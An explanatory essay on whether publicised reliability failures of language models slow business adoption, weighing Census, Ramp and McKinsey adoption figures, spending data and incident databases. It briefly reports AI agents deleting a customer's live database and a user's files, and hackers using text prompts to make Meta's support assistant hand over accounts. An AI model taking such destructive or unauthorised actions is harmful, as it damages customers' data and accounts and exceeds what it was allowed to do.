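# Do Visible Reliability Failures Slow Business Adoption of Language Models?

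## The question and what an answer would need to show

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text. It responds to a prompt, which is a request from a person or another program, by producing text, code or instructions to other software. Businesses use language models in several ways. A staff assistant drafts, summarises and looks things up for an employee, who can read the result before acting on it. A customer chatbot answers the public directly, for instance about refunds or delivery dates, usually without an employee reading the exchange as it happens. An agent is a language model that carries out a series of actions with software tools. It may search a database, change a record or run a program, then use the result to choose its next step.

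In all of these uses, a language model can hallucinate, which means it presents a false statement as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. Spelling follows recurring patterns, so models rarely misspell. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but the model can still produce a date in the right form, as fluently as it would a correct one. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected at this stage to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training aims to reduce these errors, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or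 "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Developers can make such errors rarer, but probably cannot eliminate them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses both a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input and evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. A business that uses a language model therefore has to plan for some wrong outputs. Most of them stay inside the business. A visible reliability failure is a wrong output or action by a deployed language model that becomes known outside the organisation using it, such as a court filing that cites invented cases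 or an agent that deletes a customer's data.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of recorded AI incidents, states the common worry that high-profile failures can erode public trust in AI and in the organisations that deploy it. This is background to the paper's classification of how organisations respond. The paper does not measure later changes in adoption, and trust may fall without any company cancelling a contract.

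### Four meanings of "slower adoption"

Adoption can slow in at least four ways. **Reach** is the share of organisations that use or pay for AI at all. **Depth** is how widely an organisation uses it across tasks, departments and employees. **Spending** covers subscriptions, computing and integration with existing systems. **Delegation** is how much a model may do without a person approving the result.

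The share of firms that use AI is often a poor guide to how extensively they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, and that 57% of those firms used it in three functions or fewer. In France, Genre and Parpais found that more than two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but most of these users relied mainly on general-purpose tools, notably for support work such as sales and administration.

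Surveys of adoption seldom ask about delegation. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes five levels, defined by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator commands each sub-task, while an observer only monitors an agent that otherwise runs on its own. The level is a design decision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates an agent's autonomy from its capability, meaning its performance on tests, so a company can quickly reduce delegation without changing the model. It can also keep the same level of supervision but remove some of the agent's tools.

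A company that runs an AI agent can measure how much users delegate to it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the AI developer Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent, and found that the longest unsupervised sessions had grown to more than forty minutes. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often, which a count of approvals alone would have missed.

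Suppose an insurer's chatbot misstates the terms of a policy and a newspaper prints the exchange. The insurer keeps its subscription, its AI budget and every department's access, but now has an employee approve each reply before a customer sees it. Delegation has fallen, while reach, depth and spending have not changed. The insurer would still report in a survey that it uses AI.

Amazon may be a real case of this kind, though the facts are in dispute. Its retail website had several severe outages in one week of March 2026, including one of six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that a senior vice president planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that it required such approval, and said that only one of the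 incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. It projected capital spending of $200 billion for 2026, up from $131 billion in 2025, with AI a major part of the investment. If the newspaper's account is right, Amazon delegated less to AI while its spending rose. But spending is a poor measure of Amazon's own use of AI, because the company also builds data centres to sell computing to others.

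### The argument in four premises

The argument that visible failures slow adoption rests on a chain of four premises:

1. The people who decide about AI in other organisations learn of the failures.
2. They revise their estimate of the technology's value or risk.
3. The revision changes a decision.
4. Other forces do not cancel the change.

If any of these is false, failures at one company do not slow adoption at others by this route.

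Decision-makers may not hear about failures at other companies, because companies can be badly informed about one another. In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran an experiment with about 3,300 firms in twelve European Union countries and found that firms underestimated the share of similar domestic firms investing in AI by an average of 14 percentage points. A manager who misjudges what competitors buy may also miss what goes wrong for them, although news of an embarrassing court case spreads further than news of a software purchase. Interviews would refute the premise that decision-makers hear about failures if they showed that the people who approve AI projects could recall none elsewhere, or heard of them only after deciding.

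Whether the news changes anyone's estimate depends on what people think it reveals. Wang and Laufer (2026), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, describe how a crisis at one organisation spreads to others when the public sees it as a sign of a shared fault. Experiments suggest that people readily see AI failures as signs of such a fault. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, report 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news article about wrongly cut disability benefits in Arkansas. Half read that an algorithm had made the error and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, and a sample with a technology background showed a similar gap. Dai, Wang and colleagues,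 in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), found the same tendency in four further experiments and attributed it to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

These results only partly support the premise. The participants in Longoni and colleagues' studies were not buying software for a company, and the algorithms calculated benefits or checked claims. Everyone who read about Arkansas read about a failure, by either an algorithm or a person. The gap in ratings therefore measures how much more readers generalized from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. It does not show how much the article changed their opinions.

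News of a failure may not change a manager's expectations much. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants overwhelmingly judged the failures in a set of scenarios likely to happen in real life, and someone who already expects errors learns little from another example. The experiment by Baumann and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the change. Firms that received accurate figures on their competitors gave those figures a weight of about 0.35 and their earlier belief the remaining 0.65. With that weight, if a manager expects 5 wrong answers in 100 and a news report suggests 15, the new estimate is 5 + 0.35 × (15 − 5) = 8.5. A manager who already expected 15 would keep the same estimate. An anecdote may well carry a different weight from an official statistic. The premise that visible failures change managers' expectations would be wrong if managers who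 had just read about a failure gave the same estimates of risk and value as managers who had not.

A changed estimate must also change a decision, such as whether to cancel a pilot (a limited trial before regular use), cut a budget or add a check. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to test whether news changes intentions. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom to watch one of three short videos, about AI's benefits for productivity, its potential to displace workers, or neutral facts about AI companies. The video on displaced workers lowered managers' intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, enough to put about two in three of them below the neutral group's average. The video on productivity had no significant average effect. Unwelcome news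 can evidently change managers' intentions, but this news was about jobs rather than errors, and the researchers recorded intentions in the same sitting, not purchases months later. If managers rated the technology as riskier than before but signed the same contracts with the same permissions, that would be evidence against the premise that changed estimates change decisions.

Competition is the most obvious force that could cancel the change. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, for each additional percentage point of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI, it planned to spend 0.57 percentage points more of its own investment on AI. A firm that worries about errors may therefore go ahead if it expects its rivals to do so. The same dependence could also magnify a failure's effect, because firms that expect their rivals to hesitate after the news have less reason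 to hurry. Cheaper and more accurate models also encourage adoption. The premise would be false if companies that heard of failures held back some projects but total adoption still reached the level it would have reached without those failures.

### The missing comparison

Adoption can rise every month and still be slower than it would have been without the failures, so the main difficulty is estimating the level it would have reached anyway.

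Suppose two industries, North and South, are otherwise identical, and 20% of companies in each use language models in January. That month, companies in South hear of a serious chatbot failure and companies in North do not. Over the next year, the share of companies using language models grows by two percentage points a month in North, to 44%, and by one and a half points a month in South, to 38%. The failure has lowered South's share by six points, even though that share rose every month and nearly doubled over the year. Someone who could see only South would probably conclude that the failure had made no difference. If a recession had instead slowed both industries equally, the same observer might have blamed the chatbot failure.

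Random assignment deliberately creates groups to compare. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, firms that received figures on their competitors planned to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.33% among firms that received none. Without the second group, the researchers could not have estimated the effect of the information.

When the news was not assigned at random, researchers compare the group it affected with a similar group it affected less. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* describes such a comparison for medical implants after a wave of lawsuits against a supplier of materials began in 1990. Implant patenting was about 35% lower than it would have been if it had grown at a similar rate to patenting of other medical devices. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the lawsuits, patenting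 of both kinds of device would have grown at a similar rate.

There is no clean equivalent of North for language models, because lawyers, retailers and banks read the same news. Researchers can only use differences of degree, for example between companies whose work closely resembles the failed case and companies whose work does not. Even these comparisons can mislead, because failures are more frequent where more companies use the models. A simple count across industries could therefore find the most failures among the fastest adopters and make it look as if errors encouraged adoption.

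### Four possible answers

With the comparison in place, the question has four possible answers. The table describes South relative to North under each.

| Answer | Soon after the failure | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Same as North | Same as North |
| Delay | Lower reach, depth or spending | Same as North |
| Shift to safer or supervised uses | Similar reach, less delegation or safer products | Difference in the kind of use persists |
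| Withdrawal | Companies cancel or refuse projects | Lower reach or depth |

Delay and withdrawal look alike in early figures and can be told apart only with later ones. A shift may not appear in figures on reach at all, as with the insurer above. The answer may also differ between outcomes. For example, a failure could leave reach unchanged, delay some spending and permanently reduce delegation.

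Medical scanners are an example of a shift. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans, and the press covered this and similar accidents for two years. Galasso and Luo found in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* that the heightened sense of risk led to new technologies to reduce it and to more new products. According to Brookings, patent applications in radiation safety rose by more than 100% relative to other areas of the same field. Manufacturers also revived a slower method of constructing images that cut the dose by as much as 80 to 90% in some applications.

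For AI, the corresponding shift could be towards human review or other guardrails. In human review, a person checks a model's output before anyone uses or sends it. Guardrails are any rules, checks or technical limits that an organisation places on a deployed model. Longoni and colleagues found a reason to expect such a shift. After reading about one algorithm's failure, participants rated the chance of error by another algorithm at 5.39 out of 7 if it made the final decision, but at 4.30 if it only assisted a person who made the decision. The 4.30 rating was not significantly different from the rating for a person working alone after another person's failure.

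The implant lawsuits caused a withdrawal from the market, starting with suppliers. After a manufacturer of failed jaw implants went bankrupt, recipients filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont then refused to supply any maker of permanent implants, and about 60% of polymer suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to sell to implant producers. Brookings points out that a large supplier can protect itself most easily by leaving a risky market that earns it little compared with its other business. DuPont still supplied materials for temporary implants and did not change its policy for other medical devices.

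## How business adoption is measured and how far it has gone

The US Census Bureau estimated that about a quarter of American firms used AI in 2026, while Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, put the share at 57%. The consultancy McKinsey put the share of organisations worldwide at nearly nine in ten. The three figures are compatible because they cover different organisations and are based on different thresholds for use. None of them covers language models alone. The Census Bureau and McKinsey ask about AI in general, which includes older kinds such as voice recognition.

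### What each source counts

The Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks for a year. The sample covers employers of every size outside farming. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve study.

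Only about 10% of the businesses reply. That still gives some 20,000 answers per survey, but the firms that reply may differ from those that do not. Suppose 15% of firms use AI, and users are 1.25 times as likely to reply as non-users. The survey would then show 15 × 1.25 / (15 × 1.25 + 85), or 18%. If that difference in response rates stays the same over time, it distorts the measured level of adoption much more than the trend.

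The wording of the question has mattered more. From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025 it changed this to "in any of its business functions", as Willison (2026) recounts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could fairly have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The reported share rose from about 10% to about 17% almost at once, and in manufacturing it more than doubled. Little of that can be real growth, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

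A second change followed in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The new name seems to have made little difference. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which collects figures from the survey, reports 24.6% for the last reading under the old name and 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two under the new one.

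Ramp's AI Index measures adoption from spending records rather than survey answers. It covers more than 85,000 American businesses that use Ramp's cards and bill-payment service, and it identifies AI purchases from merchant names and the line items on receipts and bills. A business counts as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product, so one subscription for one employee is enough. The index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. It also misses AI features built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. When Ramp (2025) introduced the index, it said it was "a fair criticism" that its customers may be keener on AI than other businesses.

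McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. It counts an organisation as using AI if the respondent says that it regularly does so in at least one business function. The respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The share of organisations using AI was 89%, up from 88% a year earlier. Because that share is already close to 100%, the measure can barely register further growth or a slowdown in growth.

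| Source | Organisations covered | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US employers of all sizes, one answer per firm | Any use in a business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% (fortnight to 1 November 2026) |
| Ramp | Its own US customers | Any payment for an AI product during the month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents' employers, many of them large | Regular use in at least one function | 89% (May–June 2026) |

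### How all three can be true

Part of the disagreement comes from firm size. In the population figures that Allen uses, companies with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers. Those with fewer than 50 make up 95% of firms and employ 26.6%. Large firms also use AI more. Willison's averages of six Census surveys up to 4 October 2026 give 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. The four smaller classes average about 22.6%. If every firm counts once, the overall share is

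0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23%.

If every firm counts in proportion to its employees, the same answers give

0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%.

The Bureau's researchers found a similar difference for the winter of 2025–26, when adoption was 18% by number of firms and 32% when weighted by employment. A survey of mostly large organisations, such as McKinsey's, should therefore report a higher share than a survey of mostly small ones.

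Firm size explains only part of the difference between surveys. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior executives about AI and estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Allen thinks the difference in samples is most likely the main reason this is so far above the Census figure of 18%. But the Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure for about the same time was 32%, so weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. The rest must come mainly from who answers and how they interpret the question. Executives may know of more uses than the people who fill in the Census form, about one in ten of whom answer "do not know". Executives may also feel pressure to report that their company uses AI. The question matters even within the Census survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers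 used AI for some task in 23% of firms, compared with the 18% of firms that used it in a business function.

Firm size and industry don't fully explain Ramp's higher figure either. In September 2026, half of the small businesses in its index paid for AI, while the Census averages for firms with fewer than 50 employees were between 21% and 24%. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, Ramp's share was 79.9%, while the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 39.7% for the spring. Companies that choose a newer kind of expense software are probably more willing than their competitors to buy other new software.

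The same company can also count as an adopter in one source and not in another. Ramp would count an accountancy practice that pays for a subscription nobody has opened for two weeks, but the Census Bureau would not. A café owner who writes menus with a free chatbot would count only for the Census Bureau. Changes within one source are therefore more useful than the level in any source for judging whether failures slow adoption.

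### Reach since 2023, and the dates of known failures

Under the original Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Under the broader question, it rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Ramp's index jumped after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and then climbed with some interruptions. It reached 55.9% in September 2026, up 12.1 points in a year, and 56.8% in October, according to Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

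Neither series shows a lasting break after a well-known failure. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. About 5% of American firms were then using AI, as measured by the original Census question, and the share roughly doubled over the next year and a half. After Amazon's disputed outages of March 2026, the Census figure rose from 18.9% in the two weeks ending 8 March to 19.8% in the two weeks ending 5 April.

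The closest thing to a break in adoption's growth came in the summer of 2025. In July a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and the press covered it widely. A chart that Willison reproduces shows AI use among the largest firms in the Census survey peaking at around 14% that month and slipping to about 12% by the end of the summer. Ramp's measure of paid adoption fell to 43.8% in September, its second decline that year, according to Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?*.

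The slowdown began before the Replit incident. Allen dates it to the second quarter of 2025 in the Census data, and Mousicos (2025), in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off*, reported in early June that Ramp's index had flattened after ten months of growth. The slowdown also did not last. Among the largest firms, use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October under the new question. If the Replit incident affected reach at all, it added at most a short delay to a slowdown that had another cause.

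Failures could have slowed adoption even if the curve looks smooth, partly because sampling error can hide small effects. With 20,000 answers and a true share of 20%, each survey has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so two surveys must differ by more than about 0.8 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. The real threshold is probably higher, because consecutive surveys go to different businesses. In early 2026 the measured share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks and was back at 18.9% four weeks later. A court case that persuaded one firm in 500 to wait would lower the share by only 0.2 points, too little for these surveys to detect.

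The other reason is that nobody knows how fast adoption would have grown without the failures. Publicised errors by language models have appeared steadily for more than three years. If each one discourages a few firms, adoption grows more slowly throughout, with no visible dip after any single error.

### Firms' own plans as a benchmark

Businesses' plans offer one rough estimate of that faster growth. The Census Bureau asks each business whether it uses AI now and whether it expects to in the next six months. If the share using AI six months later is lower than the share that expected to, something kept some firms from following through.

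A July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, summarised by TechInformed, compares firms' expected AI use with their actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, from 3.7% to about 4.6%, but it grew by 14%, to about 4.2%. Later, adoption grew faster than firms expected, and by late 2025 expected and actual use nearly matched. Just over 20% of firms then expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In the Federal Reserve study, Allen also found a match for early 2025, when about 9% of firms planned to use AI and the actual share reached that level by the end of June.

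More recently, about as many businesses have also used AI as had expected to. According to the Census Bureau, between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 expected to be using AI six months later. From June to the start of November, the share using it ranged from 20.6% to 25.0%. In finance and professional services, firms surveyed in late 2025 underestimated how fast use would grow. Professional services include law firms, whose mistakes with AI have been among the most public, but the published figures do not separate them from engineering firms or advertising agencies.

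Even a clear shortfall would not indicate that failures caused it. Firms also miss their plans because a budget was cut, a supplier was late or the original estimate was too hopeful, and in 2023 few managers had any experience to base an estimate on. The Bureau of Economic Analysis researchers say the later convergence is consistent with businesses learning to judge their own uses for AI.

A match between firms' planned and actual use of AI does not show that reliability failures had no effect, because the plans already reflect what managers knew when they answered. Suppose a widely reported chatbot error in January leads one firm in a hundred to drop plans to use AI. In a February survey those firms no longer expect to use it, and in August they do not use it. Expected and actual use are both one percentage point lower than they would have been, so the error creates no gap between them.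 The comparison can detect only changes of mind that came after firms stated their plans. Even then, firms that unexpectedly started using AI can offset those that unexpectedly gave it up.

Still, the record since 2025 rules out the version of the argument in which many firms plan to adopt AI, back out after reading about its errors over the following months, and are not replaced by other firms.

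### Depth and spending

Businesses have been slower to expand their use of AI than to start using it, and most of the expansion has been in large organisations. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 44% of organisations using AI were scaling it across the enterprise, meaning they had moved past experiments and pilots, up from 38% in 2025. The share using it in three or more functions rose from 51% to 56%. The share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

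That split is hard to explain by reliability failures alone. Large companies expanded their use of agents by half in a year, even though they have more public reputation to lose from an error and bad news about reliability should affect agents first, because agents act partly on their own. These companies may be better able to afford the engineers and checks that agents require. The survey does not show how much the agents may do without approval, and the weekly pattern of AI use among Ramp's customers suggests that employees still start and supervise most of it, as Stevens (2026) argues in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*.

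Reported effects on profit have not grown along with use. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents attributed some effect on earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as a year earlier, and only about 6% reported a large one. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Disappointing returns give firms a reason to hold back, whether or not they have heard about publicized failures. Returns do depend partly on reliability, because time that employees spend checking and correcting output reduces what a company gains, but neither survey measured that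 time.

Spending is far more uneven than use. Of the firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI, the median spent $16.32 per employee per month in October 2026. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median was about $10,200, more than 600 times as much. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams were responsible for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

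Ramp began publishing spending per employee in June 2026 because, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own index does not support this claim. If the share of businesses that pay for AI kept rising at the past year's pace of 12 percentage points, it would take about three and a half more years to reach 100%.

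### The slowdown of late 2026

From August 2026, AI spending by Ramp's customers nearly stopped growing. The slowdown appeared first among the heaviest users. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that median spending by the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. In September, AI's share of all non-payroll business spending fell from 5.96% to 5.77%. In October, total AI spending rose by 1.65% to a new peak, but that is an annual rate of only about 22%. Forecasters of an AI bust have cited these figures.

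Ramp raised its August figure from $7,205 to $8,568 as late transactions came in, which put it above the July figure it was first compared with. Ramp also revised July upwards, and SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), which examined the index in early November, still found the peak in July. The dip therefore appears to be real, but its size is uncertain. Ramp suggested that part of it was seasonal, because many engineers take their holidays in August.

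Data from the payment processor Stripe show a milder slowdown than Ramp's data, in which growth nearly stopped. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) reports that revenue at nearly 20,000 companies that sell AI products grew at an annual rate of about 80% in the 13 weeks to 8 November, down from 140% a few months before. The index caps each company's weight at 5% so that a few large ones cannot dominate it. The two sources need not agree, because the companies Stripe tracks also sell to consumers and to customers outside the United States.

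Falling prices explain most of it. Developers charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The average price that Ramp's customers paid fell by 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September, so a company had to use 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. Prices then kept falling. Between the last week of September and the fourth week of October, token volume among a sample of Ramp's customers rose by 37.1% while their spending on tokens rose by 8.9%, which implies that the average price dropped by about 21% (1.089 / 1.371 ≈ 0.79). The sample is not representative of all Ramp's customers, and some of the extra volume was a response to lower prices, so spending would have grown by less than 37% if prices had held.

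Customers caused part of the fall in price by choosing cheaper models. In the summer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the strongest and most expensive model on the market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that a month later it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Some companies told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for all staff because those were good enough. In the McKinsey survey in the spring, one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, as did one in four in the technology industry. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) described early adopters in June as struggling with cost shocks and wasted tokens.

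Concentration made total revenue more volatile. If 1% of customers bring in 80% of revenue and cut their spending by a tenth, revenue falls by 8%, and the other customers would have to spend 40% more to make up for it. The heaviest spenders tend to cut at the same time because they are similar companies with similar engineering teams. Budget decisions at a few hundred firms can therefore look like a change in attitude across American business, although concentration does not explain why those firms cut.

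Concerns about reliability do not explain the figures well. Token volume rose, and many companies moved to cheaper models. If companies had pulled back because they trusted the models less, they would probably have used fewer tokens, and those that continued would have had a reason to prefer the strongest models. Customer support's share of the spending that Ramp could classify also rose, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, although errors there reach the public most directly. Kharazian does not include errors among the risks to further growth, which he lists as falling prices, concentration, stagnant engineering budgets and the failure of heavy spending to spread beyond a few industries.

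Token volume does not show how many tasks were completed, since an agent that tries a job three times uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. Ramp's data also record payments but not the reasons for them. Doubts about reliability could partly explain why heavy spending has not spread, and why the median firm still pays about $16 per employee a month while a few spend thousands. A firm that never began to spend heavily because of such doubts would not appear as a slowdown in the autumn of 2026, and would look the same in Ramp's data as a firm with little use for AI.

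## What counts as a visible failure and what it costs the company involved

Visible reliability failures leave traces in the news, incident databases, company filings and share prices. Anyone who uses those records first has to decide which events count, because lists of "AI incidents" mix wrong answers from chatbots with stolen data, faked videos and car crashes.

### Four kinds of failure, and what falls outside them

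The simplest reliability failure is a false statement that someone reads and believes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) describes AI-generated guidance that reportedly misled people about hunting regulations in 2025, and wildlife agencies issued warnings. A wrong commitment is an offer to a customer that the company never meant to make, such as the one from Air Canada's chatbot. Faulty paid work contains errors that a client paid a professional to avoid, such as the reportedly fake citations in a Deloitte report to the Australian government. A harmful action occurs when an agent changes or destroys something, as when a coding tool reportedly deleted a user's files.

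The same error can belong to different groups depending on how an organisation uses the model. An invented citation counts as a false statement in a chatbot's answer to a student, but as faulty paid work in a consultant's report, because the client paid for someone to check the report and can ask for a refund.

Newspapers often report other AI incidents under similar headlines. A data leak exposes information that may be accurate. Atherton describes a sharing feature that reportedly left more than 100,000 conversations with a language model publicly visible. In a cyberattack, an outsider breaks into a system, which can happen even if the model's answers are faultless. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, and it usually becomes apparent only when someone compares many outputs. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a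 test in which two facial-recognition services attributed more negative emotions to black basketball players than to white ones. In deliberate misuse, the AI does what its user wants, but the user means harm. Fraudsters reportedly faked live video of two executives of the Norwegian bank DNB to try to obtain a transfer of several million dollars, which the bank stopped.

An attack on Meta in April 2026 is harder to classify. Meta had introduced an AI support assistant to help users recover their Instagram accounts. Hackers used ordinary text prompts to get it to link existing accounts to new email addresses, then took the accounts over. The stolen accounts included those of the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House. Allmendinger and colleagues class the case as a security vulnerability. But the assistant gave strangers access to accounts without properly checking who they were,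 which Meta did not want, so the case also counts as a harmful action by an agent and a visible reliability failure. An estimate of how often such assistants fail in ordinary use should still leave it out.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Researchers who count AI incidents rely heavily on two public collections of news reports. People submit cases to the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs an automated monitor that gathers news in many languages and recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Its software groups the articles into incidents and takes each incident's headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic,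 according to *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025).

Both collections miss failures that nobody makes public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers hold activity logs and system documentation that outsiders cannot see. Incident databases can also miss failures that are on public record. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors by AI-driven systems, none of which appeared in any of four incident databases.

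Incidents also enter the databases late. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date a database gave, the median gap was 117 days. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that counts for past years therefore keep changing. A researcher who matched database dates to the fortnightly Census figures on adoption could easily be looking at the wrong months. A large share of the entries also don't concern reliability. Malicious misuse made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected.

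Even a complete list of reliability failures would not show whether the models were getting worse. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that can raise a count: more use, more harm per use and more reporting. If companies' chatbots handled 10 million conversations in one year and 40 million in the next, while the share with a serious error halved, the number of conversations with a serious error would still double.

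| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Share with a serious error | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Serious errors | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of errors that the press reports | 1% | 1% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |

Recorded incidents double even though each conversation is half as risky. Mengesha and colleagues use the term "mitigating" for this pattern, in which more people are exposed but the harm per exposure falls. Changes in press coverage can further distort the incident count. If journalists had covered 2% of errors in the second year, the same 200 incidents would have come from only 10,000 errors, and the error rate would have fallen to 0.025%.

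Entries also vary in how many people or conversations they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two from 2024 described one person each, while the twelve from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because some summarised statements about large numbers of users.

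The raw count still has some use in studying adoption. In the example above, a manager who follows the news sees reports of about twice as many failures in the second year and may conclude that chatbots have become less reliable. If managers react to headlines, the number of headlines matters more than the true error rate. Incident counts are also only a rough guide to the number of headlines, because each incident counts once whether it drew one article or dozens. By Ledford's figures, the AI Incident Database held 3,545 articles about 721 incidents in August 2024, or roughly five per incident.

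### What companies tell investors

Managers could also learn about failures from the companies involved. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be legally liable if they mislead. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well those filings reflect AI incidents. They collected incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three databases and sorted them into 24 types of risk, such as false information or discrimination. They then sorted the AI risks in 18,229 filings by 328 companies in the same way. Language models did most of the sorting, and a human coder who checked samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages agreed closely with the results.

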